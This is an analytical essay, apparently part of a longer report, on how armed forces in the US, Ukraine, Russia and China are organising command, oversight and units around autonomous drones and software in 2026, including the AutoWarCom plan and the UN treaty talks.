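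Another clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This follows a dispute in which, according to AP, the AI company Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted on any use the Pentagon considered lawful. The clause is reasonable because forces can't have their software change during a battle. But if a developer finds the fault that makes a system confuse floats with mines and waits three weeks for permission to fix it, the officials who kept it waiting should answer for the delay.

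Other policy is changing faster. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to foresee "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". At present, a person initiates the action. The doctrine acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both can be true, because the doctrine describes future systems and the official was describing current practice. But as the fishing boat example shows, a human can be in the loop without fully understanding the decision.

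The 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon wouldn't cover the fishing-boat case, since the software that picked out the boat had no weapon and the ship that fired had a crew. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating software that merges sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. This would rightly bring the approving officer's decision under weapons policy. Officials would have to define this category carefully, because almost any program that draws a chart contributes something to targeting. They might begin with programs that label things a crew can shoot with terms such as "hostile".

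### The treaty talks of November 2026

Existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. The parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions, whatever software they use. Governments have argued for more than a decade over whether to add rules specific to these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

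The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on its legal status.

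Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, and that about 100 countries supported binding rules. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel among those opposed. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a proposal. In October, 163 states had supported a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a minority can't block a resolution.

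Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", but the International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. The Committee wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons would address the responsibility gap, which arises only when nobody could have foreseen what the machine would do. States would still have to agree on how much testing makes a weapon predictable. Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997, but the United States and Russia have never joined the mine treaty.

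### Whether a machine may direct people

A machine can also have authority over a person. If the officer sends a helicopter to join the search and the orchestrator assigns its pilot a strip, a program is directing where a person flies. In a 2024 study cited by Hepworth and colleagues, Lushenko and Sparrow asked U.S. military cadets about "centaur" teams, in which people direct machines, and "minotaur" teams, in which machines direct people. The cadets were more willing to deploy in a centaur team.

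The cadets' answers matter for recruitment and morale, and perhaps for whether soldiers would follow a machine's directions under fire. They don't establish which arrangement works better or whether the second is legitimate. Ordinary soldiers might also answer differently, because they take directions from somebody in either case, while cadets are training to become the officers whom a minotaur team would replace.

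People sometimes obey machines for good reasons. Airline pilots are trained to follow their collision-avoidance system even when an air traffic controller contradicts it. In 2002 two aircraft collided over southern Germany after one crew followed the system and the other followed the controller. The system does one narrow job in which seconds count, and its authority comes from people, since aviation officials decided beforehand that pilots should obey it.

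The same test works for a military machine. The White House memorandum defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals", which on an ordinary reading excludes software. The orchestrator can therefore plan the helicopter's route and send it to the pilot, but the pilot is bound to follow it only because the officer has adopted the program's assignments as her orders. She should tell the pilot so before take-off. The pilot also needs a person to call when an assignment looks wrong, such as a route into a thunderstorm the program hasn't detected. If nobody answers, the pilot should be free to turn away and explain later.

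Hepworth and colleagues suggest that robots will have the equivalent of a rank, to symbolize what they are suited to do and how information should flow to them. They say this isn't meant to make robots seem human. But soldiers spend years learning to obey rank, and a private who sees a sergeant's stripes on a machine may follow its instructions without asking whose order it is. A label naming the officer responsible for the machine would be more informative.

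## How are armed forces reorganising around machines?

Armed forces are still deciding what kind of unit the officer responsible for a machine should belong to. They can put machines and their crews in a separate organisation with its own commander, budget and careers, or spread them among existing ships, squadrons and battalions. The six search aircraft, for instance, could belong to the naval officer's ship or to an uncrewed aviation unit ashore that lends them to her for the day.

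If the aircraft belong to the ship, her crew can train with them every week. But the ship has room for only a few drone specialists, and their promotion depends on officers who have never done their job. When one ship's crew discovers that the software confuses fishing floats with mines, the next ship's crew may have to discover it for themselves. A shore unit would collect such lessons and could send twelve aircraft to this search and none to a quieter one. But its crews would not know the people on the ship, and in Nissen and Place's simulation inexperienced pairings accumulated unanswered questions.

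### Ukraine's two kinds of drone unit

Ukraine has a separate branch of the armed forces for unmanned systems, while ordinary ground brigades have kept their own drone units. President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered the creation of the branch, called the Unmanned Systems Forces, in February 2024. Robert Brovdi, who had built up one of the country's best-known drone brigades, replaced its first commander, Vadym Sukharevskyi, in June 2025.

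The two kinds of unit divide the work roughly by distance. A brigade's own crews watch the ground in front of its trenches and attack soldiers who approach. Under the Drone Line project, which began in early 2025, Ukraine expanded five successful drone units and told them to make a strip 10 to 15 kilometres deep too dangerous for Russian troops to cross. Infantry still has to hold the trenches, so a brigade commander may depend on a drone unit he doesn't command. He then has to ask for its help or go through a headquarters above them both.

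Ukrainian crews share targets through Delta, a digital map on which units mark what they have seen. In 2025 the defence ministry added a tool for planning drone flights, which lets commanders see who is flying where. They need it because a jammer that protects one company can bring down a neighbouring brigade's drone, and soldiers often can't tell whose drone is overhead.

Ukraine also influences its crews with points. A unit uploads video of a hit, officials check it, and the unit spends the points it earns on drones and other equipment. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, told the Guardian in November 2025 that the reward for killing a Russian soldier had doubled from 6 points to 12. Raising a reward redirects crews without an order, as a higher value does in the search aircraft's auction. But a crew that finds a target for someone else's guns can't earn points for a hit, because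 it has none of its own to film. Officials have since added points for reconnaissance and supply runs, which should help.

These counts are based on checked video, which makes them better evidence than most wartime claims, but they don't show which structure works better. Brovdi has said his force is about 2% of Ukraine's military and causes about a third of Russian losses. But the Drone Line started with units that were already successful, so they would probably have done well under any headquarters. Infantry also deserves some of the credit, because Russian soldiers have to come into the open to attack its trenches, where drones can hit them. A fair test, which few generals would run during a war, would move some average crews from the brigades into Brovdi's force, leave similar crews where they were, and give both groups the same drones and the same stretch of front.

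Brovdi's better argument for a separate drone force is speed. Ryan (2026), a retired Australian general who writes about the war, quotes him as saying that new technology sometimes overtakes a drone before the army has finished buying it. A force that only flies drones should notice this sooner than a brigade that also has to feed its troops, dig positions and evacuate its wounded.

### Russia's Unmanned Systems Troops and Rubicon

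Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, announced a separate drone branch in December 2024. In November 2025 the branch's deputy head, Sergei Ishtuganov, said it existed and that regiments and battalions were forming within it. Like Ukraine, Russia also has drone crews in its ordinary ground units.

Rubicon, Russia's best-known drone organisation, is older than the country's drone branch. The defence ministry set it up in August 2024 to develop tactics, train crews and fight. In early 2025 its crews attacked the roads that supplied Ukrainian troops in Russia's Kursk region. They also hunt Ukrainian drone pilots. While most drones need a person to steer them, killing an experienced pilot does more lasting damage than shooting down a drone.

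One Russian case shows why specialists might want a branch of their own. In September 2024, two well-known drone operators with the call signs Ernest and Goodwin died in an infantry assault near Pokrovsk. In a video recorded beforehand, they accused their commander of breaking up their drone unit and sending them to attack on foot as a punishment. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov ordered an inquiry. A regimental commander who is short of riflemen will be tempted to use his drone crews as infantry, and a separate branch gives those crews a superior outside the regiment who can object.

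### Robot assaults and drone groups in combat

Both armies use huge numbers of drones, but people steer most of them. The best-known operations in which machines worked in groups or replaced infantry also seem less autonomous when one considers the role of human operators.

| Operation | Who makes the claim | What the machines did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault near Lyptsi, December 2024 | Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade | Dozens of ground robots and small drones attacked Russian positions without infantry | Steered the machines remotely |
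| Raid on Russian bomber bases, 1 June 2025 | Ukraine's security service and Zelensky | 117 drones flew from lorries parked near the bases | Piloted the drones, with about one operator for each |
| Capture of a position in Kharkiv region, July 2025 | Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade | Drones and explosive ground robots attacked until the defenders surrendered | Steered the machines remotely |
| Bombing by small groups of drones, reported in September 2025 | The Ukrainian company Swarmer, in the Wall Street Journal | Groups of usually three drones settled between themselves which would strike and when; over 100 uses | Chose the target area and authorised the attack |

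Only the last case is a swarm in the strict sense, and it involved very few machines. Swarmer said it had used up to eight drones at once in combat and tested up to 25. The bomber raid involved far more aircraft but was closer to 117 separate flights. Ukraine's security service said software could take over if a drone lost its signal, but that software handles the last part of a flight and doesn't divide work among the drones.

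All of these claims come from the side that carried out the operation or from a company selling a product. The robot assaults still matter because they spared soldiers from attacking across open ground, one of the most dangerous jobs in the war. But brigades publicise the assaults that worked. A commander deciding whether to copy them would want to know how many robots got stuck in the mud, lost their link or hit a mine in the attempts that weren't publicised.

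### The American plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command

In the U.S. military, services such as the Army and Navy recruit, train and equip forces, and combatant commands use them. Most combatant commands, such as Pacific Command, cover a region. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command that would do some of both jobs.

His plan grew over the year. In April, according to Inside Government Contracts, he told a House committee that the Pentagon would soon announce a "sub-unified" command for autonomous warfare, one that sits under an existing combatant command. On 29 June the Pentagon created an office to manage uncrewed systems. The Department of Defense memorandum *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* put the heads of two existing drone organisations under that office but left their staff where they were. The two organisations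 were the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a partner in the orchestrator competition, and Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which works on stopping enemy drones.

On 30 September Hegseth went further and announced a full command under a four-star officer, the highest rank in normal use. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, is supposed to have "service-like authorities" and to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the whole military. It will have its own people, budget, authority to buy equipment, and dedicated careers for officers and enlisted personnel, according to Ryan's summary of the accompanying memorandum. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up a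 component command, a headquarters that supplies its share of the forces.

A one-year effort called Project Agincourt is preparing for the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command. Its leaders are Owen West, who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL who had led the development of uncrewed systems. Hegseth named the project after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen defeated a larger French army in armour, although France eventually won the Hundred Years' War, as Vincent (2026) notes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

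West and Strasiser set these dates in a memorandum of 30 November, which Vincent obtained:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces, and direct the services to create career fields for robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress on the command's powers to buy equipment and act like a service |
| 7 January 2027 | Send the President a name for the first permanent commander |
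| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability, the point at which the command can start doing its job |

AutoWarCom may change the chain of command in battle less than its name suggests. Ryan reports that it will support the geographic commands, so in a Pacific war the Pacific commander would presumably still decide what the machines should do, while AutoWarCom would supply machines, software and trained crews. The Senate's version, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, likewise provides for "operational employment through other combatant commands". This keeps one person in charge of each theatre, but AutoWarCom's crews would answer to one general for training and promotion and to another for missions, as special operations troops already do.

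The command would affect fighting units more directly through the systems they receive. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes a letter of 19 October in which West and Strasiser explained their approach. Military operators would work with robotics companies and test new systems, and the Pentagon would choose which to buy in quantity based on the results of competitions, exercises and combat. Each theatre would choose its own mix, because the Pacific and Europe need different machines.

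Letting commanders choose their machines, rather than take what the Pentagon sends, could move some decision rights towards the edge, in the sense Alberts and Hayes meant. But if commanders in the Pacific and Europe choose different drones with different software, a unit that moves between the two regions will have to relearn how the machines respond to its commands.

### Congress and the money

According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the President can establish a combatant command on his own under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, much as President Trump re-established Space Command in 2019. The Senate has to confirm the four-star commander, and the special powers over budgets and buying that Hegseth described may need new legislation.

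In June, before Hegseth announced his command, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a similar one in its draft of the annual defence policy bill (DefenseScoop, *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems*, 2026). Section 917 would permit but not require a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. According to National Law Review, the command would have its own budget line, component commands, career fields and authority to run operational tests, but less power over buying than Hegseth wants.

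The bill has been stuck since the summer. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that a vote to begin debate on the Senate version failed on 14 July, and that the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. The robotic command was still one of the unresolved differences between the two versions on 17 November. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support for the command in the bill as tenuous.

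If Congress doesn't finish the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the work starts again under the Democrats, who won both chambers in November. The deadline for naming a commander comes four days later, so a Senate with a Democratic majority would vote on the nominee. As a fallback, West and Strasiser say in their memorandum that if Congress doesn't pass legislation, the defense secretary can delegate the authorities he already has. He can't delegate powers that only Congress can grant, so such a command might have a four-star commander and a staff but depend on the services for most of its money.

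Money is the more immediate problem. The Pentagon asked for about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in 2027, up roughly 240-fold from about $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts. Myers (2026) reports in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the money to start AutoWarCom was supposed to come from a reconciliation bill, a special budget measure that can pass the Senate with a simple majority. The Pentagon wanted $350 billion for defence from that bill. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said this was "not going to happen" and suggested that about $100 billion had a better chance, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*.

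Senate appropriators have offered part of the money through the ordinary budget. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an extra $3 billion for the warfare group. That is more than ten times what the group had before, but about an eighteenth of the request. With that budget, the group could run trials and buy promising systems in modest numbers, but it couldn't equip the whole military.

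### Ryan's case for the command and the objections to it

Ryan sees three opportunities in AutoWarCom. It could bring together work on vehicles, sensors, communications and the software that interprets their data, and speed up defences against drones. It could bring soldiers closer to manufacturers so that they help develop the equipment they use, though he says this still needs safeguards against corruption. It could also give allies a model. Many Western forces have dismissed Ukraine's example as an eastern European matter, which he attributes to arrogance, but they may be more willing to learn the same lessons from the United States.

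The first two are sensible, but neither clearly needs a four-star command. Ukraine brought users and manufacturers together partly through individual brigades that dealt directly with small workshops. The third is probably true, and it's a reason for caution, because allies that copy the American structure before anyone knows whether it works will also copy its mistakes.

Critics quoted in Responsible Statecraft expect a new command to create redundancy and waste, and to slow down the technologies it is meant to promote. The Pentagon's own earlier plans support their case, since it had considered reducing its combatant commands from 11 to 8. West and Strasiser are aware of the danger, and their October letter promises, "We will not replace one bureaucracy with another." That promise is untested because the staff has not yet arrived.

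Mark Cancian of CSIS makes a stronger objection, reported in Newsinfo's Russian-language article *В США затеяли перестройку военных сил*. He argues that it will be hard to define what the command is in charge of, because "drone" covers everything from a $500 quadcopter to a $150 million Triton. A quadcopter that drops grenades has more in common with a mortar than with a Triton, which does the work of a crewed patrol aircraft. The lack of a pilot on board is therefore a weak reason to put both in one organisation.

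The Pentagon has already given way on part of this. Newsinfo reports that the services kept the largest aircraft programmes, including the collaborative combat aircraft and the Triton, when the new office took over uncrewed systems in June. But Hegseth calls the combat aircraft "autonomous fighters", which leaves some doubt about where they belong. The most defensible version of AutoWarCom would leave them with the services permanently and concentrate on small, cheap machines that every service needs and that change every few months. Ukraine's experience is also most relevant to those machines.

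### Machines inside existing American units

Hegseth is building a separate command, but he has also ordered the Army to put uncrewed systems in every division by the end of 2026 (Department of Defense, 2025). The U.S. Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026) describes teams that develop autonomous systems alongside particular divisions. One works with the 1st Cavalry Division on reconnaissance and breaching obstacles, another with the 4th Infantry Division on finding and attacking targets, and a third with the 25th Infantry Division on resupply and evacuating casualties.

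The advantage of this arrangement over a central office is that the soldiers who will need a robot to breach a minefield help decide what it should do, then train with it in the unit they will fight in. But a robot that suits one division may not suit another, and someone above the divisions has to decide which version to buy.

The US Army plans to have one headquarters oversee its autonomous systems while spreading them across its branches. Scanlon (2026), in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*, reports that a memorandum of 1 October ordered the Army to create a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. National Law Review says the same memorandum calls for autonomous units within aviation, armour, artillery, engineering and supply.

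Geographic commanders are making their own arrangements too. In April 2026, before Hegseth's announcement, U.S. Southern Command's *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) announced an autonomous warfare command for Latin America and the Caribbean. General Francis Donovan, who had led the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, ordered its creation. Four commands could thus have an interest in the same drone company in an Army division: the division itself, the Army's new command, AutoWarCom and a geographic command with its own autonomous warfare command. Before October 2027, someone needs to settle which of them can change the company's software, take its drones away, or order it to test a new machine in the middle of an operation.

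### China and centralised command

Western arguments for machine autonomy usually start from mission command. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has a more centralised tradition, in which commanders share authority with political commissars and Communist Party committees. For about a decade, its own publications have also complained of officers with "five incapables", who lack nearly the same set of abilities that mission command requires. These officers can't judge a situation, understand a superior's intent, make a decision, deploy their troops or handle the unexpected.

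Elsa Kania argued in a 2017 study for the Center for a New American Security that China's People's Liberation Army might rely more readily on automation because its leaders hesitate to trust junior officers with decisions. Machines have no political ambitions, and engineers in Beijing can set limits for every unit at once. On this view, China could get fast reactions at the edge without giving the people there more freedom.

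The opposite view is that a centralised army will struggle to use machines that decide for themselves. If a general insists on approving every attack, giving him a thousand drones only increases the number of attacks waiting for his approval. Someone must also decide in advance what a machine may do when it loses contact, and officers who have spent their careers avoiding unapproved decisions may set limits so tight that the machine can do almost nothing.

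Both views may be right about different decisions. A party leadership could let drones choose their own routes and divide up targets from an approved list, while keeping the choice of targets at the top. In January 2026 Chinese state television showed a test in which, it said, one soldier supervised more than 200 drones. That would be consistent with this pattern, but also with an American unit practising mission command. The two differ in how much the soldier may change without asking, which a television report about a successful test is unlikely to cover. PLA exercises in which drones lose contact with headquarters would be more informative, especially if observers could see whether the drones carry on, wait or return.

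### Junior leaders

In Ukraine, small drones have already changed what junior leaders can do. A crew of a few people can attack a vehicle ten kilometres away, which used to require asking somebody more senior for artillery or an aircraft. If the crew's sergeant can choose targets within an assigned area, decision rights have moved to the edge.

But the same drones send live video back to headquarters, and commanders on both sides watch it. A colonel who can see a single soldier in a trench is tempted to direct his movements, just as admirals were once tempted to meddle when they began receiving better reports. Drones therefore let a force both decentralise and micromanage, even on the same day.

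Careers have changed less, and American plans for robotics specialists are still mostly instructions to the services, with the first due on 4 December. The plans matter because a sergeant who has spent four years learning how drones fail is hard to replace, and without a career path the Army may promote her into a job that doesn't use that knowledge. But if drone specialists have a separate career and never serve in the infantry, they may not understand what the infantry needs from them, and infantry officers may never learn when to distrust a drone.

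Lieutenants may also lose practice. Young officers learn judgment partly by making small decisions, such as where to send a patrol, and seeing what happens. If software makes those decisions, officers may reach senior posts without having made many. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate's draft bill includes a proposal from senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton for the Pentagon to assess how AI affects "essential warfighter skills". That study would be useful, particularly if it began while some officers still worked without the software and could serve as a comparison.

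### Staffs and unit size

Jensen and Strohmeyer's designs for smaller staffs, which would replace many staff officers with software agents, remain proposals. So far, the American reorganisation would instead add a four-star headquarters, a component command in each service and a new Army command. Some of these may absorb existing offices, as planned under Project Agincourt, but headquarters rarely shrink when a new one is created above them.

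Replacing soldiers with robots may not make fighting units smaller. Suppose a company replaces 12 soldiers with 20 ground robots and keeps five of them in use around the clock. If each robot in use needs its own driver, three eight-hour shifts take 15 drivers. If all 20 robots need two hours of repairs and charging a day, that adds 40 hours of work, or five mechanics, so the company needs 20 people in place of the original 12.

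If better software lets one driver supervise all five robots, the company needs only three drivers and five mechanics, and it saves four people. Whether robots shrink a unit depends mostly on how many robots each driver can supervise and how reliable the robots are. The robot assaults in Ukraine used remote control, so they are closer to the first case. Their main benefit was that the drivers were somewhere safer than riflemen would have been. An army short of infantry may accept a larger unit in return for that safety.
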